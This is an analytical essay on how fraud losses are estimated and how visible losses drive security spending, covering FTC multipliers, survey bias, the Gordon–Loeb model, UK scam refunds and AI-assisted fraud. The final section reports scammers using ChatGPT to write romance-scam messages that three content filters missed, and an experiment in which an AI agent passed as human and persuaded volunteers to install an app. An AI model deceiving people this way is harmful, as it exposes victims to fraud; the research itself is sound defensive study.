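| $1,000 to $10,000 | $791 million | $11.8 billion (6.7% reported) | $11.8 billion (6.7% reported) |
| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | about $176 billion (6.7% reported) | $11.8 billion (100% reported) |
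| Total | about $12.8 billion | $195.9 billion | $31.3 billion |

The entire gap between the two totals comes from losses of $10,000 or more. None of Raval's nine cases had an average loss that high, so the FTC had no measured reporting rate for losses of that size. The upper estimate assumes that the 6.7% rate still applies, and the lower one assumes that every victim reports. Of the people who reported a loss, 13% lost $10,000 or more, and they accounted for 93% of the money reported lost.

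The same unknown explains the range for older people. If half of the over-60s who lost $10,000 or more reported the loss, the FTC's method would put their total at about $15 billion. The total would be about $25 billion if a quarter reported, and about $56 billion if a tenth did. A good study of how often people report large losses would narrow the range more than any improvement to the rest of the calculation.

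The FTC's range is about 1.9 to 15 times the losses it scaled up, which came to about $5.3 billion. It reached that sum by adding complaints that IC3 shares with it to the $2.4 billion, and by assuming that people who left out their age had the same age distribution, for a given size of loss, as people who gave it. Dividing the range by the $2.4 billion alone gives multipliers of roughly 4 and 34, which are too large.

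Bank records offer a partial check. According to the Consumer Federation, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit received 155,415 reports from financial institutions about suspected financial exploitation of older people between June 2022 and June 2023, covering more than $27 billion of activity. That total measures suspicious activity, not confirmed losses, but it does not depend on victims complaining to a government agency, and it falls well inside the FTC's range.

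### When a few answers make the total

Asking a random sample of people how much they lost avoids the need for a reporting rate, but the total can depend on a handful of answers. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2016) explains why. If 1,000 respondents represent 200 million adults, each dollar of claimed loss adds $200,000 to the national estimate, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion.

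A few answers can greatly change a survey's estimate of total losses. The FTC surveyed about 5,000 people about identity theft in 2006 and estimated losses of $15.6 billion, after discarding two answers that would have added $37.3 billion. One respondent had reported a $999,999 theft of intellectual property. The FTC's estimates for 2004 and 2008 were $47 billion and $54 billion. Losses probably didn't fall by two-thirds and then more than triple, so at least one of the three estimates is likely to be badly wrong.

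Exaggeration is hard to spot in loss surveys because there is usually nothing to check the answers against. Surveys of sexual behaviour can be checked, because men and women must have the same average number of opposite-sex partners if there are equal numbers of each. Yet men report three to nine times as many partners as women on average. The difference almost disappears among the 90% of people who report fewer than 20 partners, so most of it comes from a small number of men who give very high answers.

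Errors in loss surveys can push the estimate up or down. Florêncio and Herley conclude that they always push it up, because a person can understate a loss by no more than its full amount but can exaggerate it without limit. However, victims who forget or hide a loss pull the estimate down, and enough of them could outweigh the exaggerators.

A random sample will also usually miss the largest losses. If 1 in 100,000 of a country's 200 million adults loses $1 million, there are 2,000 victims and $2 billion in losses. About 99 out of 100 surveys of 1,000 people would include no victim and estimate the loss at zero. The other one would include a victim and estimate the loss at $200 billion, 100 times the true figure. The average of many such surveys would be right, but nobody runs enough of them.

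Fraud losses are less extreme than that, but a few victims still bear most of them. Florêncio and Herley model such losses with a Pareto distribution, in which the top fraction $P$ of people accounts for a share $W$ of the total:

$$W = P^{(\alpha-2)/(\alpha-1)}$$

The closer $\alpha$ is to 2, the more unequal the distribution. US household wealth fits an $\alpha$ of about 2.32, which gives the richest 1% about a third of the total. If a fraud affects 2% of people, a survey of 1,000 will find about 20 victims. If losses were as unequal as wealth, the top 5% of victims would account for 48% of the money, and the survey would include only about one of them.

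They test whether a survey is fragile by dividing the mean loss by the median. The ratio for US wealth is about 4.1, and they argue that measuring anything with a higher ratio would take samples too large to be feasible. In the 2017 US fraud survey, the mean was $1,090 and the median $200, a ratio of about 5.5. By this test, the survey behind the Consumer Federation's 14% can't measure total losses reliably, and the 45% share of money is fragile for the same reason.

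False reports also distort estimates more when a crime is rare. If 1% of people have experienced a crime and another 1% habitually invent things, up to half of the reported cases could be fictional. The 2017 survey found fraud among only 1.25% of adults. If victims are five times as likely as other people to respond, the survey will also find about five times too many of them.

Survey designers can limit the effect of extreme answers by capping them. The 2017 survey capped losses to protect respondents' privacy, and Morgan warns that this made the published total lower than true losses. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance also capped extreme losses in its US survey. Its estimate was $64.8 billion, compared with the $97.9 billion that the Consumer Federation got for scams alone in 2024. A cap removes real losses as well as invented ones, and real losses of $10,000 or more account for most of the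 money people report losing.

The US Federal Reserve has a better way to measure wealth. One of its surveys included a random sample of 3,824 households and another 438 from much richer groups. Fraud researchers can't easily do the same, because nobody has a list of people who lost large sums and told no one.

### What the estimates can support

Anderson, Barton and colleagues prepared *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* for the UK Ministry of Defence after suspicion that earlier studies had exaggerated the problem. For each type of crime, they set out what they did and did not know about its direct costs, its indirect costs and the cost of defending against it.

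One of the researchers, Clayton (2020), later summarised the results in round numbers. Tax, VAT and benefit fraud cost hundreds of dollars per person, frauds that had moved online, such as bank fraud, cost tens of dollars, and "cybercrime" in the narrow sense cost about ten cents. Defence cost about $100 per person. The losses are so far apart that doubling or tripling any one of them would not change their order. The researchers repeated the study in 2019 and found much the same pattern, although payment fraud had doubled, as they reported in *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), a post on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper.

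The American estimates are similarly rough. The FTC's range for all ages in 2024 works out to about $90 to $580 per person, and the Consumer Federation's $119 billion for the same year works out to about $350. Fraud therefore probably costs between about a hundred and several hundred dollars per American per year. That is enough to show that the problem is large, but not whether one type of fraud costs twice as much as another. Multiplying every category by 7.1 doesn't help with that comparison, because it leaves their ranking unchanged from the reports.

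Estimates of how fast losses are growing can be more reliable than estimates of their size. If victims report a constant share of their losses, reported and true losses grow at the same rate, and an error in the multiplier cancels out. Losses reported to IC3 rose by 26% in 2025, and those reported to the FTC rose by about 24%, from $12.8 billion to the $15.9 billion given in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. The two series are not independent, because IC3 passes some of its complaints to the FTC.

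The same reasoning applies to the FTC's wide range for older people. The Texas Bankers Association's *Older adults total up to $61.5 billion in fraud loss, per FTC* (2024) gives the range for 2023 as $7.1 billion to $61.5 billion, which overlaps heavily with the range for 2024. But from 2023 to 2024 the lower end rose by 42% and the upper end by 33%. If the FTC made the same assumptions in both years, losses probably rose.

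However, the reporting share can change. Research by Grosz and Raval, which the FTC cites, found that reports increased substantially, especially among older people, when the FTC made its complaints website easier to use. An analyst who applied the same multiplier before and after the redesign would have mistaken better reporting for more fraud.

A shift towards larger losses can have the same effect even if nobody's reporting habits change. In the earlier example, suppose the number of people who lose £50,000 doubles from 10 to 20 and nothing else changes. True losses rise by 72%, from £698,000 to about £1.2 million, but reported losses rise by 96%, because victims of large losses report more often. Something similar may be happening in the United States. Between 2020 and 2024, the number of over-60s who reported losing any money rose by 59%, while the number who reported losing more than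 $100,000 rose by 351%. The total they reported losing quadrupled, but if Americans are more likely to report large losses than small ones, their true losses grew by less.

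## When visible losses lead to spending on defence

An error in a loss estimate does the most damage when someone uses the estimate to set a budget. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) models how much a firm should spend to protect information when it knows what it stands to lose. The model can also show what happens when the firm knows only part of its loss.

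### The Gordon–Loeb model

Let $L$ be the money a firm would lose in a successful attack, multiplied by the probability that someone attacks. Let $v$ be the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm adds no further protection. The firm's expected loss is then $vL$. If it spends $z$ on security, the chance that an attack succeeds falls from $v$ to $S(z,v)$, and the firm gains

$$[v - S(z,v)]L - z$$

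A firm's net benefit from security spending is the expected loss it avoids minus what it spends. Gordon and Loeb assume that every extra pound lowers the risk, but by less than the pound before it. The firm does best by stopping when the next pound would prevent exactly one pound of expected loss.

One form they use is $S = v/(\alpha z + 1)$, where $\alpha$ measures how much protection a pound buys. The best spend is then

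$$z^* = \frac{\sqrt{\alpha vL} - 1}{\alpha}$$

Suppose the expected loss is £1,000,000 and $\alpha$ is 0.00001 per pound, so the first £100,000 of spending halves the risk. Then $\alpha vL$ is 10 and the best amount to spend is about £216,000. This cuts the expected loss to £316,000, so the firm's expected total cost, including the spending, falls from £1,000,000 to £532,000.

Suppose the firm sees only part of its loss and budgets as if that part were the whole loss. The fourth row of the table uses the Consumer Federation of America's multiplier of 7.1.

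| Share of loss the firm sees | Loss it sees | What it spends | True expected loss that remains | Spending plus remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | £1,000,000 | £216,000 | £316,000 | £532,000 |
| Half | £500,000 | £124,000 | £447,000 | £571,000 |
| A quarter | £250,000 | £58,000 | £632,000 | £691,000 |
| 1/7.1 | £141,000 | £19,000 | £843,000 | £861,000 |
| A tenth | £100,000 | £0 | £1,000,000 | £1,000,000 |

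The first pound a firm spends on security prevents about £10 of expected loss. A firm that sees only a tenth of its loss expects that pound to prevent £1, so it sees no gain and spends nothing. A firm that sees a seventh of its loss spends about a twelfth of what it should.

Small undercounts do much less harm. A firm that sees half its loss cuts its spending by 43% and ends up only £38,000 worse off. In this example, spending falls by a larger proportion than the visible loss only when the firm sees less than about 21% of the loss. Overestimates are costly too. A firm that believed its loss to be 7.1 times the true figure would spend about £743,000 and end up with the same total of £861,000 as the firm that saw only 1/7.1 of its loss. Applying the multiplier to a firm that already counts its whole loss would therefore waste as much money as failing to apply it to a firm that sees only 1/7.1.

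Even a perfect count of losses can mislead a firm, because it includes only the losses its defences failed to prevent. After spending £216,000, the firm in the example loses about £316,000. If it mistook that for what it would lose with no extra security, it would cut its next budget to £78,000, and its losses would rise again. If it kept making this mistake, its spending would eventually settle at about £115,000, roughly half the best amount.

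### The 37% limit

Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two families of $S$, the best amount to spend never exceeds $1/e$ (about 37%) of the expected loss. The example belongs to one of these families, $v/(\alpha z+1)^\beta$. For that family, the limit is $(\beta/(\beta+1))^{\beta+1}$ of the expected loss, which is 25% when $\beta$ is 1 and rises towards 37% as $\beta$ grows.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit applies to every $S$ that fits their assumptions, and Willemson showed in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that it does not. Willemson considered threats that a firm can remove completely by spending some amount $b$, with $S = v(1 - z/b)^k$ up to that point. If $k$ is just above 2, the best spend can approach 50% of the expected loss. Without one of Gordon and Loeb's smoothness conditions, $k$ can be close to 1 and the best spend can approach 100%.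 The risk then falls to zero in nearly a straight line, and a firm facing an expected loss of £1,000,000 could sensibly spend almost that much to remove the risk.

The 37% limit still covers many cases. *Investing in Cybersecurity* credits the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov with extending it to a wide range of functions. A sufficient condition is that each extra pound removes no larger a *fraction* of the remaining risk than the pound before it. To see why, write $S^*$ for the chance of a breach at the best spend. The last pound spent prevents one pound of expected loss out of the $S^*L$ that remains, so it removes a fraction $1/(S^*L)$ of the risk. Every earlier pound removed at least that fraction, which gives $\ln(v/S^*) \ge z^*/(S^*L)$. Writing $x$ for $S^*/v$ and rearranging,

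$$\frac{z^*}{vL} \le x \ln\frac{1}{x}$$

The right-hand side is never more than $1/e$. In Willemson's examples each pound removes a larger fraction than the last, so the argument fails.

For the second family in the original paper, $S = v^{\alpha z+1}$, with $\alpha$ at 0.00001 and $L$ at $400,000, spending pays only if $v$ lies between about 0.1 and 0.7. Information that is already likely to leak from many places costs too much to protect. A firm can therefore see a large loss in full and be right to spend nothing on it, because the spending would not prevent enough of the loss to cover its cost.

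Gordon and Loeb also assume that new security has no fixed cost, that the firm cares only about average outcomes, and that no loss is catastrophic. $S$ is hard to measure for a real firm, so the model is better for judging whether a firm spends too much or too little than for setting its budget.

### Losses that fall on someone else

In the model, $L$ is the firm's own loss. A firm that sees all of a £1,000,000 loss but can leave nine-tenths of it with its customers therefore has the same reason to spend on defence as a firm that sees only a tenth, and in the example neither has a reason to spend.

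Cash machines are the classic case. *Re: Most People don't Think about Security* (1994), an exchange on the cypherpunks mailing list, includes a summary of an argument by Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, that American banks protected their cash cards better than British banks did, partly because American banks were generally liable for withdrawals that customers disputed and British banks were not. Another contributor replied that American security was no better and that the banks were only better at hiding abuse, with help from the government and the courts.

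The banks' own figures could not easily have settled the argument. If a bank can hold the customer responsible for a disputed withdrawal, it has no fraud to record. The liability rule then determines both who pays and whether anyone counts the loss, so low recorded fraud could mean that a bank had good security or that it was too quick to reject complaints.

Secrecy also made it hard for designers to learn how their systems failed. Their main customers had traditionally been government agencies, which were very secretive about mistakes. Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* surveyed failures in retail banking and found that most frauds came from implementation errors and management failures, while designers had been preparing for code-breaking and other technical attacks.

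A visible loss can also lead a bank to spend on shifting the loss to someone else instead of preventing it. Anderson argues in *Liability and Computer Security* that many security systems are at least as much about shedding liability as about reducing risk. Banks use them to transfer liability to customers, and companies use them to transfer it to insurers or the taxpayer. For example, a record that someone typed the correct PIN may help a bank a good deal in a dispute, even if it does little to stop a thief. Security budgets are therefore an imperfect measure of prevention.

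### What happened when British banks had to pay

Payment scams provide a better test because the liability rule changed on a known date. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, the fraudster tricks the victim into sending the money. Until October 2024, refunds depended mostly on a voluntary code. Firms that signed it refunded 68% of the money their customers lost in 2023, while other firms, excluding TSB, which had its own guarantee, refunded 17%. Preventing a pound of fraud therefore saved signatories an average of 68p in refunds and non-signatories 17p. The firm whose account received the stolen money generally paid nothing.

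Since 7 October 2024, payment firms have had to refund eligible scam victims up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. The Payment Systems Regulator, which made the rule, commissioned an evaluation of its first year. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) estimates that the value of scams sent over Faster Payments, the main British system for near-instant transfers, was 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of about £73 million a year. Losses fell from £181 to £116 per £1 million sent, so lower use of the system can't explain the change.

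The firms with the most to lose improved the most. The five that had received the most scam money, relative to their total payments, cut that rate by between 52% and 94%. Among the five with the lowest rates, the largest cut was 23% and some firms made none. Some of this difference would have appeared without any policy, because firms with an unusually bad nine months tend to move back towards the average. But the interviews also suggest that the policy had an effect. One firm that had not signed the code described the new exposure as "the main driver behind the investment". Its chief executive led a review, the firm bought new detection models and began holding risky payments, and its losses were about 50% below forecast. Signatories, who were already refunding most victims, more often described the rule as speeding up existing plans.

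Frontier Economics estimates that the industry spends an extra £31 million to £42 million a year on detection and prevention. Fraud fell by £73 million, but total refunds did not change because banks refunded a larger share of losses (65%, up from 54%). At the new rate, banks would have refunded about £47 million more without the fall in fraud. If prevention spending caused the whole fall, it roughly paid for itself, even counting only the banks' savings.

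The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group, and Frontier Economics attributes only part of the fall to it. Some fraud may also have moved to international payments, which the rule does not cover and where scam losses rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that increase, more than half of the £73 million moved there. After accounting for administrative costs, this possible displacement and scams not yet reported, the evaluation estimates a net effect between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year. It treats this range as conservative because fraud might have grown without the rule, partly because of AI.

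UK Finance, the industry body, reported a rise in APP scam claims in 2025, probably because its totals include many scams from before the rule. Frontier Economics instead counted each scam by the date it happened. A defender who judged the rule by UK Finance's totals for that year would have concluded that it had failed.

Not all of the money lost shows up as a loss in the banks' accounts. According to PSR (2026), firms refunded 88% of the money, or £316 million, in the 18 months to March 2026, but that percentage leaves out claims the firms judged ineligible. Of about 438,300 claims, 301,500 were in scope. Banks also lose nothing when victims don't ask for a refund, however strict the refund rule, and in a survey that Frontier Economics cites, only half of victims had asked.

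The rule also leaves out the online platforms that UK Finance wants to share the cost. About 69% of these scams begin on such platforms, but those cases account for only about 30% of the money lost. In its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026), the PSR scheduled a formal consultation on next steps for December 2026.

### Publishing the losses

Governments can also try to shame firms that don't bear a loss by publishing who is responsible for it. The PSR began doing this for payment scams a year before it required refunds, publishing figures on the fourteen largest banking groups. Frontier Economics found little sign that this alone changed what firms did. Most of the firms and other bodies it interviewed mentioned the figures only when prompted, and firms used them mainly to compare themselves with rivals. Banks that ranked badly did not clearly lose customers.

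Cars are a more encouraging case, though harder to interpret. Car theft was never a hidden crime. Crime survey figures in *Reducing criminal opportunity* (Morgan, Shaw and colleagues, 2016) show that victims in England and Wales reported 95% of vehicle thefts to the police by 1991. Manufacturers could have made cars harder to steal, but they did not pay for the thefts. Owners had weak incentives as well. *Crime Prevention and the Costs of Auto Theft* (Field) estimated that car theft cost the United States $6 billion in 1985, about $45 per car, and calculated that it would be worth building a few hundred dollars of security into each one. But most of the cost reached owners as insurance premiums and government spending, which no single owner could reduce much by buying a better lock. Field argued for compulsory standards.

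The British government first tried to persuade carmakers to improve security. Research for the Home Office in the 1980s showed that better security would cost little and would not inconvenience drivers, but the manufacturers were unmoved. The government then ranked car models by how often thieves took them. In April 1991 the home secretary, Kenneth Baker, told Parliament that he had published such an index the week before and had just met carmakers and insurers (Hansard, 1991). Morgan and colleagues, however, date the first Car Theft Index to 1992, and Professional Security says that the annual series ran until 2006. In a chapter of Maxfield and Clarke's *Understanding and Preventing Car Theft*, Gloria Laycock describes the index as a lever that turned security into a marketing issue.

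Vehicle thefts fell sharply from 1993, but the index can't explain much of the start of the fall. The most effective security device was the electronic immobiliser, which stops an engine from starting without the right key, and fewer than 5% of cars had one in 1993. Thefts were also falling among cars with no security devices. Morgan and colleagues tentatively attribute between a quarter and a half of the whole decline to immobilisers.

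It is unclear how much the index did to spread immobilisers, because European law soon required them. A 1995 directive made them compulsory on new cars from October 1998, and by 1996 they were standard on 95% of the new British-made models in an industry survey. Manufacturers may have been responding to the index, the coming law or both. The United States never required immobilisers, and they did not reach half of its vehicles until about 2006, six years later than in England and Wales. The legal requirement probably sped up adoption, and its effect is easier to see than that of publicity.

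Car theft later rose again. RUSI's *The Dramatic Rise of Vehicle Theft in the UK* puts the increase since 2013 at 75%. West Midlands Police now publishes its own figures on the makes stolen most often, hoping to press manufacturers again.

American breach-notification laws go further than a league table because disclosure has consequences for the company. A company that loses customers' data must tell them, so a leak it might have kept quiet leads to letters, complaints and sometimes lawsuits. States passed these laws at different times, so Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, they used identity theft complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009 and found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

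The study measured identity theft, not security budgets. Some of the fall may have come from customers who received a warning and checked their accounts. In that case, disclosure worked by alerting victims to a possible loss rather than by changing what companies spent. The 6.1% could also be too low. People who have just received a breach letter may be more likely to notice identity theft and complain about it, and the extra complaints would hide part of the fall.

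### Attention without losses

People sometimes put great effort into defending against a harm that has caused few losses. In *The Deepfakes We Missed*, Raza (2026) classified 438 research papers on detecting deepfakes, which are synthetic images, video or audio that imitate real people. Of the 389 papers that addressed a particular threat, 276 (71%) concerned manipulated video of public figures. Another 111 concerned cloned voices, but nearly all tested recordings offline, whereas a scam call happens live over a telephone line. One paper was about fake intimate images that people make of others they know, one was about fakes passed around in messaging apps, and none was about detecting fakes in real time.

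Raza finds no documented case of a faked video swinging a 2024 election in the United States, India, Indonesia, Britain or the European Union, though researchers had been preparing for one. The harm that grew was mostly to private people. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child sexual abuse material, assessed 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025.

Raza gives reasons for the mismatch that have little to do with loss. Researchers can publish more easily when they test detectors on established datasets, and 10 of the 13 main datasets contain video of public figures' faces or of people talking. Sharing datasets of abuse images would be illegal or unethical. A fake video of a head of state also brings international press coverage and calls for research, while thousands of private victims are counted in an annual report.

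One objection to this account is that preparation may have prevented the election disaster, though Raza replies that journalists, fact-checkers and ordinary users, not detection software, caught most of the fakes that appeared. Another is that the disaster may still come, so some precaution makes sense. The count of papers is also rough, because keyword rules sorted them, nobody checked a sample by hand, and the search gave little coverage to security conferences, where some of the missing work appears. However, borderline papers went to the neglected categories, so the sorting is unlikely to explain why public-figure video dominates.

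The study counts papers rather than money, and academics do not pay for the scams their detectors miss, so it is weak evidence about how a bank would behave. It is better evidence about people who choose what to defend against but bear none of the loss, including many research funders and legislators. Their attention seems to follow the most striking single case.

Aviation and nuclear power don't fit as easily with the idea that losses drive spending. Both industries spend heavily to prevent accidents that rarely happen, so last year's losses can't explain this year's budget. American certification guidance asks aircraft makers to show that any failure that would destroy an airliner has a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Nuclear operators must satisfy a regulator before they may run a reactor. US law also caps what they pay after an accident, so a budget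 based on their own expected loss would ignore much of the possible damage. Gordon and Loeb explicitly exclude such cases, because a firm will not treat a small chance of ruin as equal to its average cost.

These industries still have excellent loss signals. Nobody overlooks an airliner crash, and investigators establish what caused it. Both industries also collect reports of near misses, which give them data to act on between disasters. They show that a loss can lead to spending on defence without being frequent or falling mainly on the operator, if a regulator makes prevention a condition of doing business.

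Visible losses are most likely to lead to spending on defence when the organisation that pays for them can also prevent them. The British refund rule is the strongest evidence for this, though the measured effect was about a fifth, and the rule may not have caused all of it. When the losses fall on other people, a good count of them can go unused for years, as happened with car theft, until a government adds a penalty or a standard. When nobody has counted the losses, defence can still get funding, but the money is likely to go to whichever harm has had the most coverage.

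## AI-assisted fraud: the money is counted, the AI is not

Losses from fraud are easier to measure than those from most AI harms. Victims usually know how much money they lost, and a bank or cryptocurrency exchange has a record of the payment. It is much harder to establish whether AI helped the fraudster. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the first in its series to count complaints related to AI. IC3, the FBI's reporting website, received 22,364 of these complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $893 million. They made up 2.2% of the year's roughly one million complaints and 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses.

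### How a complaint gets the AI label

IC3 gives each complaint one crime type, such as investment fraud, and can add "descriptors" for tracking. One descriptor is "AI Related," which the FBI defines as applying when the reported information refers to AI. The label therefore depends on what the victim wrote, and nobody has to examine the recording or the messages to confirm that AI was used.

IC3 has a nearly identical rule for cryptocurrency, which needs only "some reference to virtual currency". That descriptor covers 181,565 complaints and $11.4 billion. It probably works well because people who pay a fraudster in cryptocurrency usually have to buy and send it themselves, but victims of AI-assisted fraud may never know that AI was involved.

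| Crime type | Complaints mentioning AI | Share of all complaints of that type | Losses in those complaints | Share of all losses of that type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Tech support fraud | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
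| Employment fraud | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.0% | $2.9 million | 2.4% |

The percentages are rough because the FBI's full breakdown by crime type covers only 13,496 of the 22,364 complaints and $799 million of the $893 million.

Investment fraud makes up 71% of AI-related losses. Total investment losses exceeded $8 billion, which the FBI takes as demonstrating that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The figures don't demonstrate that, because the same gap between AI-related and total investment losses would appear if fraudsters rarely used AI and victims always noticed when they did.

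Recorded losses from voice cloning are small. The FBI puts losses from distress scams, in which a caller imitates a relative who urgently needs money, at just over $5 million. Its wording leaves unclear whether that figure covers every distress scam or only those in which the victim mentioned AI.

Employment fraud looks minor too, but for a different reason. The FBI describes online job interviews in which the applicant's lips don't match the voice, or a cough is heard but not seen. It says the goal generally appears to be access to private computer networks, so the $13 million in reported losses is a poor measure of the harm, since a company that hires an impostor may have no financial loss to report.

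IC3 has no AI figures for 2023 or 2024, so nobody can calculate a trend yet. If the count rises in 2026, fraudsters may have used AI more, or more victims may have mentioned it in their complaints.

### What victims can't see

When victims don't notice that scammers used AI, evidence of it has to come from other sources. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia, most of whom traffickers had forced to work there. These operations run "romance-baiting" scams, in which a scammer builds a relationship with the victim over weeks and then recommends a fake cryptocurrency investment. The FBI attributes $7.2 billion of 2025 losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud of this general kind.

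The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said ChatGPT was part of daily operations. A worker pastes in a rough draft or the victim's last messages, asks for a reply in a particular tone or language, and copies the result into the chat. The victim sees an ordinary text message. The complaint will describe a romance and a fake trading site, so IC3 has no reason to add the AI label.

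Gressel and colleagues found their 34 interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so the interviews are not a random sample of scam operations. Daily use of ChatGPT also doesn't mean every victim received text it had written. But even if AI helped with only half of the $7.2 billion, complaints with the AI label would cover at most about 17% of the AI-assisted losses.

People can chat with an AI for a week without recognising it, an experiment by Gressel and colleagues suggests. They had 22 volunteers chat on WhatsApp for seven days with two partners, one a person and the other an AI agent, without telling them about the AI. The agent made small typing errors, waited before replying and went offline at night. Some volunteers briefly doubted that it was human, usually because it knew too much, but on average the volunteers trusted it more than the person. On the last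 day each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI, compared with 18% for the person. This is weak evidence that AI beats professional scammers, because the percentages represent only about ten people and four, the two partners recommended different apps, and the human partners were university staff with six hours of training.

Email provides a more direct comparison. In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier to redirect a company's payments. *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) estimates what share of these emails AI wrote, using data from the security company Barracuda. By April 2025 the share was 14%, compared with 51% for ordinary spam, according to Okeke (2025). Only 135 of the 24,768 complaints about business email compromise in the FBI's figures, or about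 0.5%, mention AI.

If AI-written emails succeed about as often as others, and victims report them as often, 14% of those complaints, or about 3,470, would involve AI-written emails. The 135 would then be about 4% of the true number. The same calculation for money gives about $427 million in AI-assisted losses, of which the $30 million is 7%. Both figures are approximate, because software that detects AI writing makes mistakes and Barracuda's data cover attempts, most of which presumably fail.

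Employees would miss the AI because it mostly changes the emails' wording. Columbia Engineering quotes Hao as saying that attackers mainly use AI to reduce typos and grammatical errors, rather than to change their strategies. According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), AI-written emails are more formal and contain fewer mistakes. An employee who used to spot fakes by their clumsy English would have fewer errors to notice.

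People over 60 mentioned AI in 1.6% of their complaints, compared with 2.4% for everyone else. Fraudsters may use AI less often against older people, or older people may be less likely to recognise it, but it isn't possible to tell which from the complaints.

### Mentions of AI where no AI was used

Some complaints with the AI label probably involve no AI. Under the FBI's definition, a victim who put money into a fake fund that promised profits from an "AI trading bot" has made a reference to AI, even if the bot never existed and a person wrote every message. So has a victim who only guessed that AI was involved. For example, a grandfather may conclude that someone cloned his grandchild's voice, when a stranger was crying on a bad phone line and he supplied the name himself. The FBI also uses tentative wording, describing romance scams with a "likely" connection to AI and "potentially" deepfaked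 voices in job interviews.

In some cases AI may be what the criminal stole or copied. Among complaints about copyright and counterfeit goods, 63 mention AI, and they account for $10.1 million, or 38%, of the losses from that type of crime. Some of them could come from companies whose AI software someone copied.

Even if all 22,364 complaints were mislabelled, correcting them would remove only $893 million from the AI total. Missed cases could be anywhere in the other $20 billion in losses. Unless fraudsters use AI much less than the interviews and the email data suggest, the label undercounts AI-assisted fraud.

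### Why multiplying by 7.1 doesn't fix the count

The Consumer Federation of America got its $6.3 billion figure for AI-enabled crime by multiplying the $893 million by 7.1. The multiplier corrects for victims who never file a complaint, but not for those who complained without knowing that AI was involved.

Let $R$ be the losses in complaints with the AI label and $q$ the share of that money for which AI really was used. Let $a$ be the share of reported AI-assisted losses that get the label, and $s$ the share of all AI-assisted losses that victims report. Then

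$$\text{AI-assisted losses} = \frac{R \times q}{a \times s}$$

The Consumer Federation's calculation sets $1/s$ at 7.1 and leaves $q$ and $a$ at 1, which assumes that victims always recognise AI when it is used and never mistakenly think it was. The next table keeps $q$ at 1 and varies $a$. The last column uses a multiplier of 2.2, based on the share of money reported to the police in the 2017 survey.

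| Share of reported AI-assisted losses that get the label ($a$) | Reported AI-assisted losses | Multiplied by 7.1 | Multiplied by 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.9 billion | $6.3 billion | $2.0 billion |
| 50% | $1.8 billion | $12.7 billion | $3.9 billion |
| 10% | $8.9 billion | $63 billion | $20 billion |

Reported losses totaled $20.9 billion, so the AI-assisted share, $a$, is at least about 4% if all the AI labels are correct. It could be anywhere from there to 100%, which changes the estimated cost of AI-assisted fraud by a factor of up to 23. The two multipliers for unreported losses differ by a factor of only about three, so a better survey of how often people report fraud would not settle that cost.

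Even a perfect value for $a$ would give only the losses from frauds in which someone used AI. The loss that AI caused is smaller, because many of those frauds would have gone ahead without it. Fraudsters were sending fake invoices and running romance scams long before they had chatbots. If a scammer uses ChatGPT to polish a message that would have succeeded anyway, the whole loss counts as AI-assisted, even though AI caused none of it. Estimating the loss that AI caused would require comparing the success of similar frauds with and without AI, and the week-long experiment with 22 volunteers is only a small start.

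### What each defender sees

A chatbot provider can see the text its AI produced but never sees the payment, and it has little sign of fraud. A request to make a sentence warmer or translate it into Spanish is harmless by itself. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used content filters, from Meta, Google and OpenAI, and the filters flagged none of them.

Social media companies see the advertisements and the first contact, but scammers encourage promising targets to move to encrypted messaging apps, where the platforms can't follow the conversation. Advertisements are easier to check because the platform accepts money for them and can ask who is paying. The Consumer Federation, which is suing Meta over scam advertisements, points to the SCAM Act, a bill in Congress that would make platforms verify advertisers. Verification would work the same way whether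 an advertisement used a deepfaked celebrity or a crude photomontage.

Phone companies have the numbers, times and lengths of calls, and these look the same whether or not the voice is real. They could analyse the sound instead, but researchers have mostly tested cloned-voice detectors on recordings rather than live calls, according to Raza's count of research papers.

Police mostly have the victim's account, the same evidence that IC3 uses for its label.

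Banks see the most of this fraud, but usually not the part that used AI. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) collects the reports that financial institutions must file about suspicious activity. In November 2024 it issued an alert on deepfakes aimed at financial institutions (FinCEN, 2024). FinCEN had seen more reports describing suspected deepfakes since 2023, and America's Credit Unions' *FinCEN issues alert on deepfakes targeting financial institutions* quotes the alert as singling out "fraudulent identity documents" that criminals used to get past identity checks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FinCEN Warns of Criminal Use of Deepfake Technology to Circumvent Controls* (2024) says the alert also covers romance scams, fake family emergencies and business email compromise.

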